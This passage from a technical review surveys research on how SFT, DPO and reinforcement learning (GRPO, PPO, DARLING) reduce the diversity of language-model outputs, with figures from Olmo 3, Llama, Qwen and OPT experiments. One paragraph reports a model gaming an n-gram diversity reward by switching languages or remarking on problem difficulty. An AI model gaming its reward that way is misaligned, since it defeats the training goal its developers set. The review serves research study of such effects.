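Across repeated samples for the same post, the RLHF model had much lower lexical and semantic diversity than the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, another family of base models from Meta, and found the same pattern in three of them. Each table cell gives the SFT score, then the RLHF score.

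| OPT model | Lexical diversity, same post | Semantic diversity, same post | Semantic diversity, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

The largest RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post sixteen times, for a semantic score of 0.06. But its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's on the semantic, lexical and logical measures. Kirk and colleagues found slightly lower diversity across posts in LLaMA, and took this as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input. Given the OPT results, that conclusion is weak for larger models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model looks more like the steady model in the persona example, because its summaries vary little between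 samples and a lot between posts. The comparison with personas is loose, though, because a Reddit post determines far more of its summary than a persona determines of an answer.

The loss of diversity didn't depend on an accurate reward model. For the two smallest OPT sizes, the reward models agreed with human raters only 48% and 50% of the time, which is about chance, and lexical diversity still fell from about 0.8 to 0.15. This fits the formula for the optimum, where differences in score can concentrate probability on a few texts even if the scores are inaccurate.

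Another result does not fit the formula well. Kirk and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, expecting larger values to keep the model closer to the SFT model, whose outputs are more varied. Instead, as β increased, summaries of the same post became less diverse, and summary quality generally fell. The researchers do not explain why. The runs may have ended far from the optimum, since PPO's estimate of the penalty from individual samples is noisy, and a larger β adds more of that noise to every update.

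RLHF made summaries less varied, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred them to the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the models hadn't trained on. Best-of-16 did better still. All three methods did worse on news than on Reddit posts by about the same amount, so RLHF had no particular advantage in generalising. In a small human check on 25 news articles, people preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, which didn't reproduce the gap in GPT-4's judgments.

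The evidence that RLHF generalises better comes from instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues evaluated LLaMA 7B models trained by the AlpacaFarm project. The RLHF model's lead over SFT grew on unfamiliar instructions with several linked steps. But their initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity between these models. They suspect that the diversity measures suit short texts and that the RLHF model's longer answers distort the results. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but they found the clearest gain in generalisation and the loss of diversity on different tasks.

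### GRPO against training on the model's own answers

In the summarisation experiment, SFT trained the model on human text and reinforcement learning trained it on its own text, so the data and the algorithm changed together. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that both train a model on its own answers in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, and used 1,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem during training.

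The two methods were GRPO without a KL penalty and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which keeps only the shortest correct answer and trains the model to reproduce it. A second version of RFT added a KL penalty. Each method ran three times with different random seeds.

| Measure on GSM8K | RFT | RFT with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
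| Change in entropy of final answers | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Distinct three-word sequences, correct solutions only | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.436 |
| pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

In every run, GRPO lowered the first three measures and RFT raised them. Much of the difference in final answers comes from accuracy, though. Each problem has one right answer, so a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, and its answers have fewer chances to differ. When Rath and colleagues compared exactly four wrong answers per problem, GRPO's were only 2 to 3% less varied.

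The comparison of correct solutions avoids this problem. The share of three-word sequences that were distinct was 15% lower in GRPO's solutions. These solutions were also longer, at about 296 tokens compared with 273, and longer texts repeat themselves more, but cutting every solution to at most 157 words still left a gap of 14%. These figures come from only two runs per method because a logging error destroyed the data for one seed.

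GRPO produced about 11% more correct solutions than RFT, which may have lowered its diversity score because pooling more text gives sequences more chances to repeat. Even if the extra solutions contained nothing new, they would lower the score by only about 10%, so they probably don't account for the whole gap. RFT raised the other diversity measures, so part of the gap between the two trained models may come from RFT adding variety, as well as from GRPO removing it.

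Pass@k shows almost none of this. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the formula contains nothing about how the model solves it. Suppose one model uses a single method and succeeds 60% of the time, while another has six methods and succeeds with each 10% of the time. Both have a pass@8 of 99.9%.

The models also solve nearly all of GSM8K within eight attempts, which could hide a difference between the methods. Rath and colleagues therefore tested them on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where the models solved fewer than 67% even with sixteen attempts. GRPO did better than RFT at one and two attempts, but the researchers detected no difference at four or more. Neither method improved on the starting model on these problems. RFT scored 3 to 3.5 points lower than the starting model at up to four attempts,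 and GRPO was statistically indistinguishable from it.

In this experiment, the GRPO recipe produced a model with less diverse outputs than the RFT recipe did. The experiment doesn't show which difference between the recipes caused this. GRPO makes wrong answers less likely and scores each answer relative to the others in its group, while RFT trains the model to imitate one short answer and ignores the rest.

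### How the loss spreads to unsolved problems

GRPO gets no direct training signal from a problem when the model's answers are all wrong or all right. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the model's answers to unsolved problems still become less varied during training. Training on other problems must therefore reduce the variety of these answers.

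In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and kept a running count of the different final answers each model gave to each training problem. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from each starting model without further training. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but the starting models eventually solved more with the same number of samples. On problems that remained unsolved, the models in training had also given fewer different answers.

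Song and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more certain on problems it can solve, and that this certainty transfers to problems it can't. The shared features that Tomihari measured would produce this transfer. The comparison is weakened by a difference between the two sets of unsolved problems. After training, the model failed some problems that the starting model had solved, and easier problems may produce fewer distinct wrong answers, which could explain part of the difference late in training.

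Their remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the reward. The first version depends on history. If the model has given answer a to problem x a total of N(x, a) times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably help on new ones, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until it has appeared four times and a negative one after that. Song and colleagues apply the update only to the reasoning, not the final answer, to stop the model from earning the bonus by attaching random numbers to the same reasoning.

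A history bonus can reward all eight samples in a group for giving the same rarely seen answer. A second method, Batch, therefore penalises each answer according to how many others in its group match it. The table shows pass@32, averaged over four sets of test problems. The two training sets are MATH and DAPO, which is harder.

| Model and training problems | GRPO, best checkpoint | GRPO, end of training | Batch, end of training |
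|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 46.5% | 39.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama, DAPO | 47.4% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, MATH | 63.4% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, DAPO | 62.7% | 58.0% | 59.4% |

By the end of training, Batch had made up 30 to 44% of what GRPO lost after its peak, and its single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher than GRPO's in all four cases. The history bonus with a constant gave the highest single-attempt accuracy in three of the four cases, but its final pass@32 was lower than GRPO's on Qwen trained with MATH.

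Batch recovered answer diversity only on unsolved problems, where it raised the number of distinct answers in groups of eight samples from 4.8 to 5.4. On solved problems, the number stayed at 2.3. The bonus compares only final answers, so it does not reward the model for reaching the same correct answer in a different way.

Other exploration methods produce gains of similar size. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a method called VEPO with GRPO over three pairs of runs at each of two model sizes. VEPO's pass@32 was 1.2 to 1.6 points higher in every pair. Its lead in average accuracy was larger, at 1.9 to 2.4 points, so the improvement isn't mainly in output diversity.

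Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower pass@k. In *PRISM* (2026), it raised an SFT model's pass@64 on mathematics but lowered it in all four tests on code. The paper attributes this to the shift from SFT data to reinforcement learning data, which differed between the two domains. When SFT used a method for preserving variety, pass@64 was higher both before and after reinforcement learning.

### DARLING and rewards for variety

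Training can also reward differences in meaning, an approach that can be used for jokes, stories and advice as well as for problems with a final answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING) in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*.

The model first writes a group of responses to one prompt. A classifier, which Li and colleagues trained on human judgments, then decides for each pair whether the two responses are equivalent in meaning, and equivalent responses form a cluster. The diversity of a response is the share of the other responses that lie outside its cluster. *Creative Priming* (2026), which uses DARLING as a baseline, writes this as

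$$D_i = \frac{G - |\mathrm{cluster}(i)|}{G-1}$$

where G is the size of the group. The final reward is the quality score multiplied by D.

Li and colleagues illustrate the clusters with four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Those two each have a diversity of 2/3, and the other two each have a diversity of 1. Adding invented quality scores to the example shows the effect of multiplying quality by diversity.

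| Joke | Quality | Quality minus group average | Quality × diversity | Product minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke 1 | 0.9 | +0.125 | 0.6 | −0.025 |
| Bug joke 2 | 0.9 | +0.125 | 0.6 | −0.025 |
| Different and good | 0.8 | +0.025 | 0.8 | +0.175 |
| Different and poor | 0.5 | −0.275 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Training on quality alone would reinforce the bug jokes most. DARLING makes them slightly less likely, strongly reinforces the good alternative, and still discourages the poor joke. If all the responses fall into one cluster, every D and every reward is zero, so the group has no effect on training. DARLING therefore can't restore variety that is no longer in the samples.

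The product also works only when quality scores are positive. With a quality score of −1, a repeated response would get −0.67 and a unique one −1, which would favour repetition. *Creative Priming* describes a related method that avoids this by first passing the quality score through a logistic function, whose output is always positive.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama chat models for open-ended tasks, using 10,000 prompts from real conversations and a reward model that scored quality. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts the meaningfully different responses to a prompt. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4o to compare answers and corrects the score for length.

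| Model | Distinct responses | Distinct four-word sequences | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, before training | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

GRPO reduced the 8B model's distinct responses by 61%, one of the largest losses in this literature. The number of distinct word sequences barely changed, so measuring only wording would have missed the loss. DARLING kept the variety and improved quality more than GRPO did. Its advantage held at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, so raising the GRPO model's temperature was no substitute for training with DARLING. On a set of hard prompts outside creative writing, DARLING's win rate was slightly lower than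 GRPO's, at 31.1% against 33.9%.

Two details make DARLING's diversity result less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the reward and the test use the same definition of "different". Unlike the GRPO baseline, DARLING also doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that magnifies tiny differences in score when all the responses are about equally good. Adding the diversity reward alone raised the number of distinct responses from 2.08 to 3.35, removing the division alone raised it to 2.28, and doing both raised it to 5.49.

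In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for a single shop or website for a leather wallet and adds that the user doesn't need to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which is more useful variety, but it attached a long justification to each suggestion.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, using a new classifier trained on another language model's judgments of whether two solutions were equivalent. Across four competition benchmarks, DARLING's pass@1 was higher than GRPO's by 3.5 points for the 4B model and 1.9 points for the 14B model, and its pass@128 was higher by 7.6 and 10.2 points. Li and colleagues use pass@128 to measure diversity, but it doesn't distinguish between different routes to the same answer, as Rath and colleagues showed.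 The larger gain at 128 attempts does show that the models trained with DARLING could solve problems that those trained with GRPO rarely or never solved.

Results depend heavily on which diversity measure is used as a reward. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics, the model learned to increase this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's. On open-ended prompts, the same reward produced 3.59 distinct responses, compared with 5.49 for DARLING.

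Other designs measure how similar responses are instead of classifying them as equivalent or different. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which score a group of responses by the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it falls smoothly from 1 for unrelated responses to 0 for identical ones. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that continues pretraining on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, so that the model samples more kinds of story for reinforcement learning to reward.

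### Story patterns that diversity rewards miss

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, questions whether training methods designed to preserve diversity keep the variety that readers would notice. It examines two features of stories: the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even with these methods. The paper tentatively attributes the collapse to preferences hidden in the reward signal, which grow stronger throughout training.

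DARLING's formula allows this problem because a diversity reward preserves only the differences it measures. Suppose a model writes eight stories with different characters, settings and plots, and the classifier puts each in its own cluster. Every story then has a diversity of 1, so its reward equals its quality score. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that end in hope, those stories get higher advantages in group after group, and the diversity term does not offset this. After enough training, the model could write stories about a lighthouse keeper, a surgeon and a lost dog that all move from grief to hope.

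This limits what a good score on one measure can establish, but it doesn't refute DARLING, whose outputs did become more varied in a sense that human labels support. GX-Chen and colleagues' reward rescaling doesn't guarantee an even mix of emotional arcs either.

### Differences in scale and starting point

Two of these experiments give some idea of how the effects change with model size. In Kirk and colleagues' OPT models, RLHF removed most of the variety among outputs for the same post at every size from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In Li and colleagues' Llama models, GRPO removed 61% of the distinct responses at 8 billion parameters and 22% at 70 billion. The larger model ended with nearly as few distinct responses as the smaller one (2.31 against 2.08), but it had started with far fewer.

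Earlier training stages may be responsible for that narrower start. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that SFT reduces semantic diversity more in larger models. If so, reinforcement learning might remove less diversity from a large production model than from a small experimental one because SFT has already removed more. Comparing the two Llama models can't settle this because they come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, which Meta may have post-trained differently.

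Several of the starting models had also been through their developers' full post-training. An experiment that begins with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct measures what additional reinforcement learning does to a finished chat model, and the first round may have had a different effect. The direction of the effect can also depend on the starting model. Rath and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs.

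## Released checkpoints compared stage by stage

Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of post-training. Researchers can sample from these checkpoints to measure how much each stage changed a real chat model. This only works if the developer discloses what the stages were.

### A collapse wrongly blamed on RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture by the pseudonymous author janus, compared two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the base model davinci and the instruction-trained text-davinci-002. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt was "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there was no one answer. When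 janus replaced the second sentence of one such reply and let the model continue, it still ended with exactly the same sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to RLHF. Janus later added a correction because several credible sources had said that OpenAI didn't use RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained that model by SFT on human-written demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. The post's observations were still sound, but they were evidence about SFT.

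Another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then tested the successor, text-davinci-003. The preference for 97 did not recur, and across four prompts the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two trained models. The writer Gwern objected that next-token entropy can miss a loss of variety, because a model can have many options for each word and still end every story in a wedding party. Gwern also found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's. The test weakens the case against RLHF, but a few prompts about random numbers can't show that RLHF preserves variety.

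RLHF may also have reduced text-davinci-002's diversity indirectly. The highly rated outputs used for its SFT came from earlier models, and if RLHF had narrowed the range of some of those models' outputs, SFT would have taught text-davinci-002 the same narrow range. Comparing checkpoints shows the stage at which a model lost diversity, but the cause may be how developers trained the models that wrote its examples.

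### Three lines of Olmo 3 models

Olmo 3 avoids most of this uncertainty because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and a checkpoint for every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, three each from the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. They sampled sixteen answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on fifteen tasks that included summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values.

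| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million examples with reasoning, written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 pairs | About 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | Starts from Think's SFT checkpoint; about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | About 260,000 pairs, some from longer conversations | Same method as Think |
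| RL-Zero | None | None | Applied directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, precise instruction following or a general mix |

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the developers' own report, adds some details that affect the comparison. The base model was trained on instruction data and reasoning traces late in pretraining, so its answers may be less varied than those of a model trained only on ordinary text. Think and Instruct used the same reinforcement learning method but separate datasets. Think's reinforcement learning also included general chat and other prompts whose answers no program can check, so not all of its rewards depended on whether an answer was right or wrong.

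### How much diversity each stage removed

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On the Vendi scale, sixteen answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones, and sixteen from either the finished Think or Instruct model were equivalent to about 1.8. Both finished models lost about 80% of the base model's diversity on one-sentence news summaries and 78% on conversations about contested values, but Think lost only 38% on geometry problems.

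SFT removed the most diversity in both lines, and DPO removed a lot only where much remained after SFT. On the six Instruct tasks where SFT had removed less than 25% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed about another 45 percentage points on average, compared with only about 8 points on the seven tasks where SFT had removed more than 45%. A stage's average loss therefore depends heavily on the stages before it, and the same DPO procedure might look harmless in one model and destructive in another. The DPO data also differed between the lines. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Instruct's pairs encouraged concise answers, which may have contributed to its larger loss.

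Instruct's figure of −38 combines two rounds of SFT. The first, which Instruct shares with Think, removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The second, on Instruct's own data, restored 24 points. SFT can therefore increase the diversity of a model's answers as well as reduce it. Here, the second round restored six times as much diversity as reinforcement learning did in Think.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to the breadth of their data. Think's examples came from only two models, whose answers may have been similar, while Instruct's came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who want varied outputs to use examples from many models. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared only two lines, which also differ in their prompts, their starting checkpoints and whether the examples contain reasoning.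 They describe Think's larger loss of diversity during SFT as uniform across tasks, but in their own scores Instruct loses more on two of the fifteen tasks, IFEval and WildBench.

DeepSeek-R1 had already gone through reinforcement learning, which raises the same possibility as with text-davinci-002. If that training narrowed DeepSeek-R1's answers, SFT passed some of the narrowness on to Think, and it appears in the table as a loss from SFT.

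### The GSM8K exception

Instruct lost an average of 5 points per task during reinforcement learning. More than half of the total loss over all fifteen tasks came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it lost 37 points. It also lost 12 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 9 on algebra. The median loss was 1 point.

GSM8K is also unusual because DPO had just increased Instruct's diversity there. The semantic score was 0.105 after SFT, 0.141 after DPO and 0.078 after reinforcement learning, so DPO had added over half of the diversity that reinforcement learning removed. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80% during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated probability on the dominant correct method, as plain gradient updates would do. Think's diversity on GSM8K could not fall much further, because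 its sixteen answers were already equivalent to only 1.3 distinct ones.

### Whether reinforcement learning restored diversity in Think

Think's semantic diversity rose on thirteen of the fifteen tasks during reinforcement learning, though only barely on some. Karouzos and colleagues call this a reversal and suggest that, without a KL penalty, the model could again produce kinds of answer that SFT and DPO had suppressed. But the gain is only 4% of the base model's diversity, and it comes from a single training run, so agreement across tasks doesn't show that a second run would produce the same result.

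The other diversity measures also complicate this account. The table shows averages of the paper's scores for the eight tasks outside reasoning and code. The logical measure is close to 0 when the answers imply one another, 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they tend to contradict one another.

| Measure | Base | Think after SFT | Think after DPO | Think after reinforcement learning |
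|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.379 | 0.147 | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Logical diversity | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

During reinforcement learning, the semantic diversity of Think's answers rose while their lexical and logical diversity fell. Measuring only wording or contradictions would have suggested that this stage made the answers slightly less varied.

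On all three measures, reinforcement learning moved Think back towards its SFT checkpoint. Some quality scores also returned to their SFT levels. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, a judge model preferred Think's answers to the base model's 84% of the time after SFT, 95% after DPO and 84% after reinforcement learning. On the one-sentence news summaries, the win rate against reference summaries was 96% after SFT, 91% after DPO and 96% after reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning undid part of what DPO had done and did not produce new kinds of answer. Average scores can't confirm this, because two checkpoints with equal scores may still give different answers. One test is whether the final model's answers resemble the SFT checkpoint's more than the DPO checkpoint's.

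The absence of a KL penalty can't be the whole explanation either, since Instruct was also trained without one and its diversity fell slightly. None of the Olmo 3 models has a matching run with a penalty. The rewards for chat prompts could have favoured answers that DPO had made less common, but the published scores don't show whether they did.

Over all of post-training, Think's lexical diversity rose on ten of the fifteen tasks, while its semantic diversity fell on all fifteen. The largest lexical gains were on stories, conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. Lexical diversity fell on one-sentence news summaries, school mathematics, algebra and two of the three code tasks.

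### Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model

RL-Zero is the best test of reinforcement learning on its own, because its base model received no other training. Its 93% retention seems to conflict with the theory that, without a KL penalty, both plain gradient updates and accumulated noise should make one correct answer displace the others.

But most of the RL-Zero models had learned little that these tests could detect. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of problems correctly on the first attempt. The six RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, while Think scored 93% and Instruct 80%. A judge model preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time. The theory predicts a large loss of diversity only when training removes most wrong answers. If wrong answers remain nearly as common as before, the right ones should keep roughly their old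 proportions.

The prompts may also have hidden some of what the models learned. Ettinger and colleagues warn that, in studies of this kind, fixing the prompt template can improve scores more than reinforcement learning does. An RL-Zero model tested with unfamiliar prompts may behave much like the base model in both accuracy and diversity.

A later code model, from the Olmo 3.1 release, is harder to dismiss. Its developers trained it for more steps, and its single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was 66.5%, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Semantic diversity on the same problems rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. The base model's accuracy is so low that much of the improvement probably came from learning to return code in the expected form, and the diversity score includes wrong programs. Even so, reinforcement learning greatly changed this model's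 performance on HumanEval without reducing the overall variety of its outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that the type of reward predicts how much diversity a model retains. The model rewarded for following precise instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity, the one rewarded for working code retained 88%, and those rewarded for mathematics fell in between. They attribute the difference to pass-or-fail tests of code, which allow fewer solutions than the other rewards do.

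The detailed scores don't support this ranking well. The instruction-following model's 99% depends on CRUXEval, a task about predicting what code does, where its diversity doubled. Without that task, it retained 93%. The model trained on a general mix of rewards retained about 87% over all fifteen tasks, slightly less than the code model, although it kept more diversity on code tasks. The two code models also differ from each other almost as much as the reward types do. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and code, the original code model retained 85% of the base model's diversity, and the one trained for longer retained 94%. With only one or two models per reward type, the ranking could easily come from chance or from other differences between the runs.

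Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, may be one way to keep more diversity in the finished model, but Think and Instruct also had no KL penalty during reinforcement learning. RL-Zero differs from them because it skipped SFT and DPO, and it was more diverse but much less accurate. The researchers also ran the Think models with their reasoning suppressed, which did not restore the lost diversity overall.

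### Branching factor

A different measure gives a check on the order of the stages. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that includes and extends *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), measures how many plausible next tokens a model has on average as it writes. This is the branching factor:

$$\mathrm{BF}(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, N is the number of tokens in the response, and H is the entropy of the whole response, calculated with natural logarithms. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of ten steps, it has 1,024 equally likely responses, and its branching factor is 1,024 to the power 1/10, or 2. If only one token is possible at each step, its branching factor is 1.

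Yang estimates the entropy from 50 sampled responses per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, because there are too many possible responses to list. For short responses, the estimate uses the probabilities of all the candidate tokens at each step. For long ones, it uses the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the response gets longer. Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions, and the gap was often largest at the start of the response.

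Like token entropy, the branching factor doesn't separate variation in wording from variation in content. A model that always tells the same story but freely swaps synonyms can score high, while one that picks among ten fixed 500-token stories scores 1.005. The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so raw values are comparable only between models that share one.

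Response length also affects the average branching factor. Yang found that the branching factor tends to fall as a response continues, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Replacing the model's earlier text with random tokens raised the branching factor sharply, but it fell again as the model continued. A stage that makes responses longer can therefore lower the average even if the model has as many options as before at each position.

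Yang measured the branching factor of two OLMo 2 models, from the generation before Olmo 3, on a story-writing task.

| OLMo 2 model | Reduction at SFT | Reduction at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT narrowed the smaller model's outputs more than DPO did, but DPO narrowed the larger model's outputs more. The stage that narrows outputs most can therefore differ even between two sizes in the same family. The result also conflicts with the idea that SFT always reduces diversity more in larger models. Yang stopped at the DPO checkpoints, so the result provides no evidence about reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the models' later training with verifiable rewards.

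To study reinforcement learning, Yang used checkpoints from two open-source projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. In these, the same SFT stage is followed by either PPO, which is the reinforcement learning algorithm, or DPO. On the story task, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from the SFT model, PPO reduced it to 2.19 and DPO to 2.17. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods among these released models, and it provides no evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's output more than DPO does.

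After SFT, PPO lowered the branching factor by only a further 7%, but that is an average per token, so the drop compounds over a response. For a response of 100 tokens, the effective number of possible texts is the branching factor to the power of 100, so PPO reduced that number by a factor of about 1,150. Many of the lost texts would have been rewordings of one another, and the branching factor doesn't measure how many different stories were lost.

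A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preference pairs from the updated model kept a higher branching factor than ordinary DPO. Yang suggests that fresh samples expose the model to kinds of answers missing from a fixed dataset, and groups PPO with ordinary DPO as an offline method. But PPO also trains on fresh samples from the current model, and it narrowed the model's outputs about as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh samples alone can't explain the difference.

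Another experiment suggests why SFT can have such a large effect. Yang let the base version of Llama 3 70B write responses, but had a small chat model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure of the next one. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang concludes that the base model already contains narrow ways of continuing a text, and that a few assistant-style words are enough to lead it into them. If so, SFT could remove much of the variety in a model's answers just by teaching it how to begin them.

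The Olmo 3 results for stories agree fairly well with the PPO result. On WritingPrompts, SFT removed 56% of the base model's semantic diversity in Think and 49% in Instruct. Reinforcement learning then removed about 3% of what remained in Think and 10% in Instruct. In the DARLING experiments, by contrast, GRPO cut distinct responses by 61% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, which had also been through post-training. One likely reason for the difference is that the Llama run used a reward model on open-ended prompts throughout, while much of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used checkable tasks. That doesn't explain the PPO result, because that checkpoint was also trained on human preferences. The branching factor may have missed part of the loss there, since it counts options for the next token, and distinct word sequences barely changed in the Llama experiment even though distinct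 responses fell.

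## How much of the lost diversity was worth keeping

The diversity measured at each training stage includes every difference between answers, even between a right answer and a wrong one. The decline across stages might therefore come mostly from the removal of bad outputs. Researchers test this by measuring diversity only among outputs that meet a quality standard.

### Variety among correct answers

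Karouzos and colleagues separated genuine narrowing from the removal of errors on six Olmo 3 tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, they measured the average semantic distance between all sixteen answers, and then between the correct ones alone. Suppose post-training lowers the average for all answers from 0.20 to 0.10 and the average for correct answers from 0.12 to 0.06. The second drop is 60% as large as the first, so 60% of the lost diversity counts as genuine narrowing and the other 40% as the removal of errors.

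| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| School mathematics, algebra and geometry | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Under 10% |

On these figures, the objection mostly holds for code but is largely wrong about instruction following. Both the HumanEval and IFEval figures are uncertain, though. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, so the HumanEval figure may compare the base model and the post-trained models on different problems. IFEval checks only whether a response meets its constraints, so a poor response can pass and be counted as diversity worth keeping.

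Majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, benefits from varied answers. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, from 93% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this small gain to Think's near-identical answers, which provide no independent signal. But Think could have gained at most 7 points, and the base model was still 13 points behind it after voting.

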